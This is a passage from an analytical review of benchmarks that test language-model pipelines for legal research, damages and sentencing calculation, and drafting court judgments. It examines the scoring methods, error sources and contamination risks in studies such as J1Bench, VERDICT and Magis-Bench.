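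Some of those failures may have been correct answers from memory, since the models scored 56% to 67% with no documents. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it had written the questions. But a drafting stage is in a worse position than these models in one respect, because it is instructed to write a judgment and usually has no option to decline.

### A real case for the wrong point

A search of case law can return a real precedent that has similar facts but establishes a different rule, or that comes from a country whose rule does not apply. For example, English and Singaporean courts use different tests for when one person owes another a duty of care, so an English negligence case may be the wrong authority for a Singaporean dispute even when the facts are very similar.

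Lee and colleagues measured how much stating the legal principle in a search query helps models find the cited case. They extracted 100,890 pairs, each consisting of a cited case and the principle it supported, from 8,523 judgments of Singapore's Supreme Court. They trained and tested 11 search models, including BM25, several versions of BERT (an older type of language model) and three larger legal models. Each model had to find one cited case among 999 others picked at random. When the query was a short summary of the facts, the best model, SaulLM-7B, ranked the right case first 5.9% of the time and in the top ten 27% of the time. Adding the principle raised these figures to 24% and 67%.

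The principle came from the finished judgment, so the query behind this apparently large gain contained part of the court's reasoning. Lee and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on 50 cases, in which DeepSeek V3 predicted the principle from the facts. The right case ranked in the top ten 28% of the time with the facts alone, 34% with the predicted principle and 74% with the real one. A pipeline that searches before analysing the dispute, like the six-stage program, is closer to the first two conditions. A real search would also be harder because a full database contains many similar but wrong cases, rather than 999 random ones.

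A program can find the right case and still misread it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) tested commercial research tools that search legal databases before answering. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. According to an earlier preprint of the paper, the tools sometimes presented a litigant's argument as the court's ruling, or followed a lower court where a higher one had decided otherwise.

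Newer tools do better. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 American legal research questions. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), the legal products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT, which could search the web, 80%. A comparison group of lawyers scored 69%, which suggests that human research is not an error-free standard either. The questions differed from those in the earlier test, so the figures don't show exactly how much the technology improved.

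### Law that has changed

Dense retrieval has trouble telling the current version of a law from an old one, because the two may differ by a single word or number and so have almost the same embedding. The program therefore needs reliable dates for each version, including old ones, since a court may have to apply the law as it stood when the events took place. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* reports that repealed Saudi articles were among the main triggers of invented citations, and argues that retrieval solves the problem only if the collection records what lawmakers have amended or repealed.

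South Korea replaced its fire safety codes in 2022, but Chae and colleagues note that commercial search engines often still rank the old codes first because people have clicked on them so often. Their own collection includes only law in force on 30 April 2025, so their search results don't reflect this problem. Case law also goes out of date. Stanford HAI reports that Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

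An up-to-date text of a statute may not be available. Parliaments usually pass amendments as instructions, such as replacing one word with another in a sentence. Someone then has to apply them to produce a consolidated version, the full text as amended. In France, according to *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023), this version has no legal value, and only the original law and its amendments are authentic. A pipeline that searches consolidated French law therefore relies on an editor's work.

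*Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could incorporate amendments into the text of German laws. The test used 908 amendment-law pairs from four major codes. The output was 93% to 99% similar to the correct text, but it matched exactly in only 50.3% of cases with one amendment and 20.5% with a chain of amendments. Some mismatches may be harmless, so the mismatch rate is not an error rate. However, legal experts who read the output found errors that mattered. Similarity scores are bad at revealing such errors because, for example, dropping the word "not" from a long article barely changes the score.

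A model can misquote a law even when given the correct version. *BLT* (2023) gave models an amended section of American law and asked for its text. In 17 of 1,000 attempts, Claude 2.1 returned the section without the amendment, presumably from memory. The model is old and the rate is low, but the mistake would be easy to overlook in a draft.

### A false source that looks official

In more recent tests, models have shown the opposite problem, following a wrong document even when they would have answered correctly without it. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. They tested seven models with no source, with the true documents, and with altered documents in which a model had changed details such as dates, scope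 or the relation between provisions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No source | True source | Altered source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

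With altered sources, most models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The false text led them to a particular wrong answer, although the prompt allowed them to disregard a misleading source. The effect was strongest for questions on whether a law was still valid. On implied repeals, Gemini's score fell from 98.8% with the true source to 4.7% with the altered one. Altering a fifth of the text was enough to reduce GPT-OSS 20B's score to 36%.

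Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy and consider it especially severe in law. Its greater severity in law is doubtful, because four of the seven models scored even lower on medical questions with altered sources. The term "sycophancy" may also be too harsh. Retrieval is supposed to make a model rely on the document over its memory, and a model given only one version of a regulation has no independent way to check that version's date. Whoever runs a pipeline therefore has to control what enters the collection, because they can't rely on the model to detect a bad source.

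### When the search is perfect

A model that finds the right law may still be unable to use it. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could predict if India's Supreme Court had rejected an appeal or allowed it at least in part. The study compared seven combinations of facts, case summaries, statutes and precedents as inputs, using nearly 5,000 cases. The statutes and cited precedents came from the judgment itself, so they simulate a search that finds exactly what the court relied on.

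Given only the facts, Llama 3.1 8B was right 51.1% of the time, little better than chance. When it was also given the court's own statutes and precedents, it was right 50.6% of the time, and legal experts rated its explanations lower, at 3.9 out of 10 instead of 4.5. It is a small model from 2024, and a current one might make much better use of the same material.

Nigam and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from another comparison. The model scored 62.3% when given a summary of the whole case and 67.1% when also given the statutes. But the prompt for writing those summaries called for the court's ruling as well as the facts and issues, so the input may have contained the answer. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how retrieval would help in a case that no court has decided.

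## Tests of damages, sentences and written reasons

Once a pipeline has the facts and the law, it must set the damages or the prison sentence, then write reasons for the result. Most tests of these stages supply settled facts, which makes them easier than a live case would be.

### What goes into a damages figure

A court does four things to reach a damages figure. It finds which losses the plaintiff has proved, and it applies the law on which heads of damage (types of loss) a plaintiff can recover. It uses discretion where the law gives no formula, as with a sum for distress or each side's share of the blame. Finally, it does the arithmetic. A calculator tool makes the arithmetic reliable but can't detect wrong inputs.

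The claims in the Song case come to 63,900 yuan. This example uses an invented ruling, in which the court holds the kindergarten 80% liable and accepts the medical costs, the lost wages and 1,000 yuan of the transport costs. The court finds no adequate proof that Song needs future treatment, and it adds 3,000 yuan for distress. The last column of the table shows the award if a pipeline wrongly treats that need as proved.

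| Item (yuan) | Claimed | Illustrative ruling | Future treatment wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | 6,900 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| Lost wages | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Transport | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Future treatment | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Proved losses | | 11,900 | 51,900 |
| 80% of proved losses | | 9,520 | 41,520 |
| Distress | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Award | | 12,520 | 44,520 |

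The mistake makes the award about 3.6 times as large, although the arithmetic in both columns is correct. In the six-stage program by Lin and colleagues, the damages calculator takes its findings from the fact analyser, so a better calculator would return the same 44,520 yuan. The judge step could catch the mistake only by searching the original case text for evidence that supports the 40,000 yuan.

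Some choices in the calculation are legal, and a calculator gives an exact answer whichever rule the pipeline follows. The table applies the 80% share to Song's financial losses but not to the sum for distress. Applying it to both would give 11,920 yuan. If Song is the injured child, the lost wages presumably belong to a parent, and someone has to check that the law allows the child to claim them.

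### Calculations with the facts supplied

*Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could calculate compensation from findings that someone else had already made. The 743 test questions came from Chinese court documents about dismissed workers, work injuries and traffic accidents. Each was supposed to contain every fact needed for the calculation, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the final sum exactly.

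The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 82% of the work injury sums right, 75% of the dismissal sums and 64% of the traffic accident sums. Seven models specially trained on legal texts averaged between 4% and 15%. The answer key may contain mistakes, because GPT-4o extracted the questions and answers and people checked only part of the results.

Some of the errors were in basic arithmetic. HanFei, one of the legal models, multiplied a monthly salary of 7,076 yuan by three and got 24,792 instead of 21,228. It then added 35,280 to that wrong figure and got 48,984, although the two numbers add up to 60,072. A calculator would prevent these mistakes, and newer models probably make far fewer of them.

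Other questions required the model to decide which items to include in the sum. In one, the correct answer was only the payment under compulsory insurance, which was capped at 10,000 yuan, so a model that added up all the bills would be wrong. In another, it was a death benefit that excludes the funeral allowance. These are small versions of the Song problem, and they are easier because the question already lists the proved losses.

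### Sums with no formula

Damages for distress are harder to test because no calculation produces them. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues, 2026) uses awards by the European Court of Human Rights for the suffering and humiliation people experience when a state violates their rights. The Court sets these sums by what it considers fair.

The models had to predict the total award in each of 2,897 judgments from December 2021 to March 2026. They received the facts, the rights the Court found the state had violated, and background data such as the country and year. The table compares some of the models with simpler methods. "Guided" means that the prompt led the model through the relevant considerations.

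| Method | Average error | Cases off by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | €11,713 | 67% |
| CatBoost, a statistical program using case features | €9,881 | 83% |
| Median award in 20 similar earlier cases | €10,177 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, guided | €10,782 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, guided | €16,266 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | €25,438 | 63% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4's average error was more than twice that of always predicting zero. Always guessing €3,200, the median award in the older cases, gave an average error of €11,006, and no language model reliably beat that with prompting alone. ModernBERT, a smaller language model trained on the older cases, did somewhat better, with an average error of €10,133. Taking the median of similar past awards worked about as well as any other method, and a pipeline could do this without using a model to generate the figure.

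The ranking depends heavily on the measure, though. CatBoost had the smallest average error but was off by more than 50% in the largest number of cases. Some very large overestimates raise GPT-5.4's average error, while its typical error was €4,800. It also predicted an award in almost all of the 953 cases in which the Court awarded nothing, and each of those predictions counts as off by more than 50%. When those cases are excluded, GPT-5.4 was off by more than 50% in roughly 44% of the rest.

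The overestimates follow the same pattern as the 44,520 yuan for Song. In a case with 90 applicants, Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €450,000, exactly €5,000 each, but the Court awarded €12,500 in total. In another, with 195 applicants, it predicted €1.5 million and the Court awarded €7,500. Pu and colleagues found that the models' reasoning often looked plausible even when the amount was far off.

They also tested two kinds of help a pipeline might provide. Replacing the long statement of facts with a short list of extracted features reduced the average error in six of eight comparisons, which gives some support for using a separate case structurer. Adding similar cases with their awards had mixed effects. It lowered the average error of GPT-OSS-20B from €16,748 to €11,674 but raised that of GPT-5.4 from €16,266 to €22,051.

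The test is harder than a pipeline's task in one way, because it hid the amounts the applicants had claimed. A pipeline would know that Song asked for 10,000 yuan, and a claim usually caps the award. When Pu and colleagues supplied both the claims and the Court's reasoning about compensation, the average error of a tool-using version of Qwen3.5-Plus fell from €18,220 to €8,810. But that reasoning often shows whether the Court made an award, and it doesn't exist before a court decides.

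A miss is also not necessarily a legal error, because several amounts may be defensible on the same facts. The test therefore measures how well a method follows the Court's practice. Judges could reasonably differ over whether Song should get 3,000 or 5,000 yuan for distress, but reasonable disagreement probably does not explain a gap between €7,500 and €1.5 million.

### Fines and prison terms

Judges also have discretion in criminal sentencing, but usually within a range set by statute. Tests therefore tend to give partial credit for a sentence close to the real one. *JPO* (2026) argues that exact matching is often too strict because a sentence depends on the aggravating and mitigating factors in each case.

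A theft case printed by Wu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *JUSTICE*, shows how the credit works. The defendant broke into a home with an accomplice and stole jewellery. The court sentenced him to six months in prison and a fine of 2,000 yuan, while an existing drafting system called MRAG gave him ten months and 3,000 yuan. The scoring formula is

score = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here, a is the generated figure and b is the real one. A prison sentence of ten months instead of six scores 0.60, and the fine scores 0.67. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for fines, prison terms in months, and payments. Because the formula measures relative error, a sentence of five years instead of three also scores 0.60, although the defendant would spend two extra years in prison rather than four extra months.

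The benchmark LawBench uses a gentler formula for prison terms, which *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) sets out:

score = 1 − |log(a + 1) − log(b + 1)| / log 216

Under this formula, the same ten-month sentence scores 0.92. Two systems could therefore make the same mistake and score 0.92 and 0.60 under different formulas, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the first is much better at sentencing. Any report of "accuracy" on prison terms, including that of the VERDICT pipeline, needs to state the scoring rule.

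Wu and colleagues' system, using a small Qwen model, scored 0.709 for prison terms and 0.597 for fines on JuDGE, a collection of Chinese criminal judgments. If every error were the same size, a score of 0.709 would mean a sentence of about eight and a half months, or a little over four, where the court gave six. The score for naming the right charge was much higher, with an F1 of 0.968. Charges are easier to predict because the facts of a theft usually make the charge clear but don't determine the number of months.

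Errors in months would be easier to interpret than either formula, especially if reported with the share of sentences outside the range the law allows. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) measures sentencing error in months. The error grew when the researchers removed the module that renders the judgment, but removing the module that checks the legal reasoning with formal logic reduced overall performance the most.

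### Deciding before writing

Many drafting systems retrieve relevant law and then write the whole judgment in one go, so the model chooses the criminal sentence while generating the text. Wu and colleagues argue that human judges usually reach a preliminary conclusion before writing, and their system adds a stage for this.

The system first retrieves ten statute articles and the most similar earlier case. A model then reads the facts, the articles and the main points of the earlier case, and returns only the applicable articles, the charge, the prison term and the fine. A second model writes the judgment from the facts, the first model's output, the full text of the earlier case and a template. In the theft case, the first model returned seven months in prison and a fine of 2,000 yuan, much closer to the real sentence than MRAG's result.

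Wu and colleagues measured the value of the stages by removing them. The table gives their results on JuDGE with the Qwen model. The last column, BERTScore, measures how close the words in the generated reasons are in meaning to those in the real court's reasons.

| Version | Prison-term score | Fine score | Similarity of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.709 | 0.597 | 0.864 |
| No intermediate conclusion | 0.553 | 0.438 | 0.856 |
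| No retrieval | 0.653 | 0.514 | 0.851 |
| Neither | 0.675 | 0.514 | 0.855 |

Removing the intermediate conclusion lowered the prison-term score by 0.156, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that the stage is vital. The benefit may be smaller, because the system in the last row, which had neither retrieval nor an intermediate conclusion, scored 0.675, and adding both raised the score by only 0.034. Retrieval without the intermediate stage produced a lower score than using neither, and the same happened with another model and on a second dataset. The writing model may have copied the prison term from the retrieved case, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

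The low score of 0.553 may also be partly due to how that version was set up. MRAG also passes retrieved statutes and cases directly to the writing model, but it scored 0.677. The gain of about 0.03 over MRAG is probably a fairer estimate of what the full system adds.

Regardless of these scores, an intermediate conclusion is useful because a human judge can check its four short items much faster than a finished judgment, and can correct the prison term before any model writes reasons for it. When Wu and colleagues replaced the intermediate conclusion with the real court's conclusion, the final documents improved significantly. The writing stage evidently relies on the conclusion it receives, so it would probably write a fluent justification for a wrong prison term.

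### Form, outcome and reasons

A good draft has to meet three separate requirements. It has to read like a judgment and contain the required parts. Its order has to be correct, which under the illustrative ruling means awarding Song 12,520 yuan. And its reasons have to support that order, for example by explaining why the evidence didn't prove the need for future treatment. A draft that rejects the future treatment but awards 44,520 yuan contradicts itself, and a judge step could detect this from the text alone. But a draft can also be consistent and wrong, as it would be if it accepted the treatment and awarded the same sum.

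People can rate an answer's form highly even when its result is wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked four law students to rate answers to 40 of the traffic accident questions on completeness, coverage of the legal elements and conciseness, but not on whether the sum was correct. DISC-LawLLM averaged 4.1 out of 5, although it got only 18% of the traffic sums right. A small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained averaged 4.7 and got 47% right, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 and got 64% right. The small model's training had rewarded it for including certain legal keywords, which may have raised its ratings.

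Automatic measures of text similarity have the same weakness, since most of a judgment's wording stays the same whether the sentence is six or ten months. In Wu and colleagues' results, removing the intermediate conclusion cut the prison-term score by more than a fifth but lowered the similarity of the reasons by less than 1%.

*Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* treats higher similarity scores as confirmation that its system handles complex legal logic well, but these scores measure only how close the generated text is to the court's. Legal experts may also rank systems differently from automatic measures. In *Vichara* (2026), which covers Indian appeals, automatic measures favoured the explanations by Qwen2.5-7B, while three practising advocates preferred those by GPT-4o-mini.

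Hu and colleagues tried to measure the legal content more directly, using 3,462 Chinese civil, criminal and administrative judgments. The models received the court's findings of fact and had to write the reasons and the order. Each draft got separate scores for matters such as the statutes cited, the claims upheld and the sums payable, rather than one overall grade. To score the reasons, a model grader listed the main points in the draft and in the reference judgment and labelled how well they matched. Each point linked a fact, a rule and a conclusion. A formula turned the labels into a score.

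This can reveal a missing payment that a similarity measure would not detect. But it compares the draft's reasons and order separately with those of the real court, so a draft could score well on many of the reasons and then order something that doesn't follow from them. A sound argument that the court did not use would score badly.

The theft case shows why matching the court's reasons is not enough. MRAG's draft and the real judgment gave nearly the same reasons. The defendant had broken into a home with someone else, and he had confessed, which allowed a lighter punishment. The sentence was ten months in one text and six in the other. Those reasons fit both sentences, so they don't explain why either is right, in the real judgment or in the draft.

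*AppellateGen* comes somewhat closer to testing the link between reasons and result. A model grader gives separate marks for the verdict, the facts, the law and the logic of the response to the grounds of appeal. Its marks correlated strongly with those of four legal experts on 50 cases. That correlation does not show how often the grader misses a weak argument in an individual judgment.

The most demanding of these tests for complete judgments comes from Brazil, where aspiring judges take written exams. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 74 questions from eight of these exams. Sixteen questions required a full judgment, eight civil and eight criminal. One civil question concerned a company's unpaid payroll contributions of 200,000 reais. The model had to rule on each argument, including whether the claim was out of time and whether a cap limited the amount on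 which the company owed contributions.

Four language models marked the answers out of 10 against the exam boards' official marking schemes. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview did best, averaging 6.97 over all 74 questions. Across all the models tested, the average was 4.68 for the shorter legal analysis questions, 4.39 for criminal judgments and 3.89 for civil ones. Hu and colleagues also found that models generally did better on Chinese criminal cases than on civil ones. Civil judgments may be harder because the court must rule on a different set of claims and defences each time, whereas a conviction follows a more regular pattern of charge, circumstances and sentence.

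The averages include many small models, and newer models may well score higher. The exams also supply the facts, and candidates may not add any, so they test legal analysis and drafting but not fact-finding. A model with a perfect score could still award Song 44,520 yuan if an earlier stage of the pipeline had listed the future treatment as proved.

All four graders put Gemini-3-Pro-Preview first and ranked the other models in almost the same order. Their marks differed more than their rankings: GPT-5.1 gave Gemini-3-Pro-Preview 6.45, while Gemini-3-Pro-Preview gave its own answers 7.43. Pires and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write answers using the marking schemes, and the graders gave these 9.96 on average. The graders can therefore recognise an answer that covers everything in the marking scheme. However, no human examiner marked any of the answers, so the graders may still overlook subtle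 errors of law in well-written judgments, a risk that Pires and colleagues acknowledge.

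## Tests of whole pipelines against decided cases

Tests of single stages usually start from clean input, but in a whole-pipeline test the pipeline has to produce much of that input itself. Researchers take a case that a court has already decided, hide the decision, run the pipeline on the remaining material and compare the output with the reference judgment. He and colleagues did this in 2024 with 420 Chinese judgments, and more recent tests have the same basic design. The score reflects mistakes that pass from one stage to the next, as well as anything the judge step corrects or makes worse. It doesn't show where a mistake began or how many wrong drafts reached the judge step.

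### The J1Bench cases

The Song case comes from J1Bench, a set of 93 Chinese civil cases within the larger benchmark by Jia and colleagues. The model under test presides over a simulated hearing, which is harder than writing a judgment from a file. GPT-4o plays the lawyers for both sides. The model starts with the court's procedure and the findings of neutral third parties, and has to get everything else by questioning the lawyers. It has up to 50 turns to go through preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and a decision.

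GPT-4o did best, scoring 87.0 out of 100 for following the procedure but only 28.5 for its judgments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.8 for its judgments, and its hearings lasted 1.2 turns on average. The most common failure was a hearing that ended without a judgment, so the low scores partly measure how well a model can run a hearing. Newer models would probably do much better.

In one case, a driver's tyre burst when the car hit a dip in the road. The company that maintained the road had put up no warning signs. The real court held the company liable but found that the driver had also failed to take reasonable care, and it awarded 1,040 yuan for the tyre. GPT-4o held the company fully liable. According to Jia and colleagues, the model had cited only basic provisions of the Civil Code and missed the more detailed interpretations by the Supreme People's Court. A reviewer who read only this draft would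 find little wrong with it, because the error was leaving out the driver's share of the fault.

Lin and colleagues left out the hearing and gave each system the claims, both sides' statements and the other information as one text. They used 16 cases for tuning and 77 for testing. The table compares one direct call to a model, a hand-designed court simulation, and AFlow with and without the specialised legal stages.

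| Model | One direct call | Hand-built court system | AFlow | AFlow with legal stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 33.25 | 40.00 | 34.03 | 44.29 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 23.77 | 37.66 | 24.16 | 41.82 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 27.66 | 35.97 | 30.26 | 37.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.69 | 39.48 | 38.44 | 50.26 |

The legal stages helped with all four models. AFlow cost about the same with specialised stages as without them, averaged over this benchmark and three others, so more spending doesn't explain the gain with Gemini-3-Flash. Both versions cost about 13 times as much as direct calls. The highest score in the comparison was 54.81, from DeepSeek-V3.2 with the legal stages and a different method of connecting them.

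The score of 44.29 is the model grader's average mark for coverage, on a scale of 0 to 10, multiplied by ten. It is not the percentage of judgments that were right. Over 77 cases it comes to 341 of 770 possible marks. A system could get that total by earning four or five marks in every case, or by earning full marks in 34 cases and almost none in the other 43. A court would want to know which of these happened, but the average does not show it. There is also no separate mark for the sum awarded, so a draft that awarded Song 44,520 yuan instead of 12,520 could still earn credit for holding the kindergarten liable.

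*LegalWorld* (2026), a simulation of trials and appeals, uses a model grader too, but it also extracts elements from the generated and real judgments, such as whether an appeal court affirmed, reversed, sent back or modified the decision, and compares them by fixed rules. Separate results for each element are easier to interpret than a single coverage score.

With Gemini-3-Flash, the lead over the hand-built system is 33 marks across 77 cases, or less than half a mark per case. The ranking is the same with all four models, which makes pure luck less likely, although all four were tested on the same cases. The result also depends on the grader. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o's marks differed from human evaluators' marks more in civil court than in any other scenario.

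None of these results isolates the effect of the judge step. Of the two AFlow programs for Gemini-3-Flash, one ends by rewriting a draft and the other by choosing among three drafts, but nearly all their earlier steps differ too. Grading both the draft and the final text from the same run would have shown whether the rewriting helped, with little extra work.

### VERDICT, a pipeline with a supervisor

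The VERDICT pipeline by Liao and colleagues handles criminal cases and includes an explicit reviewer. It starts from a statement of facts, about 330 words on average, so it does no fact-finding from evidence. Its output is a short verdict with reasons, rather than a full judgment, and gives the applicable law articles, the charge and the prison term.

The pipeline divides the work among five model roles. A clerk lists the important facts, such as the defendant's intent, actions and their consequences, without suggesting a charge. An assistant searches the statutes and selects about five articles. A drafting judge, which is a small Qwen model with extra training on criminal cases, recommends an article and briefly explains why. A supervisor checks the recommendation against the facts, the statutes, similar earlier cases and short rules that a model has distilled from such cases. It then passes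 or rejects the draft, with comments. After a rejection, the drafting judge tries again, but after three rounds the draft goes forward even if the supervisor still objects. A presiding judge, which is the judge step in this pipeline, then issues the verdict.

Liao and colleagues give an example in which the supervisor catches a mistake. A man named Zhang, drinking at a public barbecue stall, hit a stranger with a beer bottle because the stranger had looked at him. The drafting judge recommended the article on intentional injury. The supervisor rejected this because Zhang was venting his anger in a public place, and the pipeline ended with the correct article, on "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". The supervisor could check the draft against a stored rule that linked exactly those circumstances to that article. A reviewer without such a rule might well have accepted the draft.

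If the printed prompts are complete, no stage of the pipeline reviews the prison term, the part of the verdict it most often gets wrong. Under these prompts, the drafting judge provides only an article and an explanation, and the supervisor checks only whether the article is suitable. The prison term first appears in the presiding judge's output, after the last review. However, Liao and colleagues mention a sentencing rule as a possible reason for rejection when they describe the design, so the actual system may check more than the prompts suggest.

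The main test used 8,199 cases that Chinese courts decided after 1 January 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the full system, versions with one component removed, and two alternatives that could search the same statutes.

| System | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VERDICT | 90.56 | 85.84 | 45.68 |
| No multi-agent workflow | 87.32 | 83.48 | 39.50 |
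| No memory of earlier cases and rules | 86.55 | 81.30 | 44.71 |
| No specially trained drafting model | 87.57 | 82.60 | 42.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 83.01 | 81.44 | 35.38 |
| AutoGen, a general multi-agent debate | 84.26 | 77.99 | 29.32 |

Prison terms are grouped into about ten ranges, and an answer counts as correct if it falls in the same range as the real sentence. The figure of 45.68% therefore does not measure how far off the wrong answers were.

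The multi-agent workflow added 3.2 percentage points for law articles, 2.4 for charges and 6.2 for prison terms. The gain for prison terms is about 500 cases in this set, but it may not extend to rarely imposed terms. The version without the workflow did slightly better on prison terms (30.15 against 29.32) when measured by macro-F1, which counts every range equally however few cases it has.

Removing the workflow takes out several stages at once, so the gain could come from the clerk's list of facts, the supervisor's comments or the presiding judge. No reported version removes only the supervisor or only the presiding judge. The scores cover only the final verdict, not how often the supervisor catches errors or raises false alarms, although both rates would be easy to calculate from the explicit pass/reject answers. AutoGen's debate did worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone on charges and prison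 terms, which suggests that extra model calls are not enough by themselves to improve results.

The memory contributed more than the workflow to the results for articles and charges, but the pipeline adds a finished case to its archive only if the verdict matches the real one. In a live court, there is no real verdict yet when the pipeline finishes. The pipeline could wait for the human judge's decision, but if the judge simply signed a mistaken draft, the archive would store the mistake as confirmed experience. Later drafts could then repeat it, and the supervisor would consult the same archive when checking them.

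Other designs check the work of earlier stages before the last one begins. In *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an auditor compares the retrieved material with the source documents before an adjudicator writes the judgment. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) has a "senior judge" model compare the facts that a "junior judge" extracted with the full case text. That could catch an omission like that of the doctor's opinion in the Song case before the last stage begins. LegalGraphRAG did better than competing retrieval systems, but this result is also for the whole system and doesn't show how many errors the auditor caught.

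### Starting from a hearing

Some newer pipelines start from what people say in court instead of a judgment's statement of facts. This is more realistic, because the pipeline has to identify which statements matter. *Lawgic* (Li, Chen and Miao, 2026) presents a pipeline for civil cases that works from trial transcripts. It combines reasoning from precedents with reasoning from rules, and it saves reasoning that it can reuse in later cases. In tests on labour arbitration, it predicted outcomes and identified the relevant law better than several other methods based on language models, but this comparison does not establish that it is accurate enough for an arbitrator to rely on.

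*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a hearing in which models play the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge. Another model summarises each important phase for use in the next. The final model call writes the judgment from the case materials, the summaries and any statutes it retrieves. On 100 Chinese civil cases, a model grader scored the results out of 10, with 35% of the weight on the outcome and 25% on the amounts.

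| Model in the judge role | Judgment written directly from the facts | Judgment after a simulated hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.11 | 5.19 |
| DeepSeek | 4.68 | 5.03 |
| GLM | 4.98 | 5.31 |

The gains were small, and with Kimi the outcome score fell slightly, from 5.31 to 5.25. The hearing most consistently improved decisions about who was liable and for what share.

Chen and colleagues then changed one thing at a time on 30 of the cases, where the normal setup scored 5.47. Using a much smaller model for the summaries lowered the score to 5.00, even though the same model wrote the judgment, so the judge step apparently did not make up for what the summaries lost. Presenting the evidence in a different order lowered it to 5.09, which is worrying because the order should not affect the result. With only 30 cases, some of these differences may be due to chance.

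The quality of the advocacy had an even larger effect. A stronger plaintiff raised the score to 5.82, and a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a plaintiff who argues clearly helps the court see what each claim involves. It is also possible that plaintiffs had won most of these cases, so anything favouring the plaintiff moved the output towards the reference judgment. The higher score would then reflect greater bias, not better judging.

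*JusticeAxis* (2026) moves further from written summaries by using 256 criminal cases from 18 countries with publicly available recordings or footage. A system must use this evidence to produce a charge, an outcome, a sentence and reasons. The score compares the system's outcome with the recorded one. The quality of the argument is subject to constraints but is not scored separately, so a pipeline could match the court's outcome with an argument that a court would reject.

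### How the answer gets into the test

A test on decided cases is fair only if the pipeline has no access to the decision. One risk is that the judgment was in a model's training data. The 2025 cases in the VERDICT test reduce this risk because Liao and colleagues chose them to be newer than their models' training data. Test sets have to be replaced as models are updated, since a case that was new to one model may be in the training data of the next. The risk may be particularly relevant to JusticeAxis because cases with public footage probably attracted news coverage, so the training data may include their outcomes.

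Searching the web creates a similar risk. Lin and colleagues used online material to design their legal stages, so they told the model not to search for the test questions and filtered out documents that named the benchmarks. They also had a model inspect the 266 documents retrieved for J1Bench, and it found no test questions or answers. These checks cover the design of the stages but can't rule out that the models had seen the judgments in training.

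The more common problem, which also affects tests of fact extraction, is that the facts come from the judgment itself. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the last model call normally receives the facts that the real court established. Without them, the score on the 30 cases fell from 5.47 to 4.95. This drop is larger than any gain from adding a simulated hearing, though those gains were measured on the full set of 100 cases. A pipeline that scores well with the court's own findings may do noticeably worse on a pending case.

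*MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns decisions by the British data protection regulator into 950 multiple-choice questions, and takes both the facts and the legal rules from the text of those decisions. It tests whether a group of model calls can combine facts and rules that someone has already selected. It does not test whether they can make that selection, which is a large part of deciding a case.

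### Which cases have an answer

Whole-pipeline tests also leave out cases that never reach a full judgment. If Song and the kindergarten had settled, their case could not have entered J1Bench because there would have been no reference judgment. *AppellateGen*, the benchmark for appeals, started from 4.7 million Chinese court documents and kept only 7,351 matched pairs of first judgments and appeal judgments. Many cases had no appeal, and many appeals ended in mediation or withdrawal. Others dropped out because their documents were incomplete or too short.

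Liao and colleagues also narrowed their 2025 set to charges and law articles that appear in a 2018 collection. This allows a direct comparison between the two sets, but it removes new offences and newly relevant articles. A court would probably most want a careful check in those cases, because a pipeline has few precedents to imitate.

### When the court was wrong

Courts make mistakes, so a reference judgment may be wrong. In *AppellateGen*, appeal courts reversed 10.7% of the first judgments, close to the national rate in China from 2021 to 2023. A pipeline that reproduced all those first judgments, including the mistakes, would have received a perfect score when tested against them.

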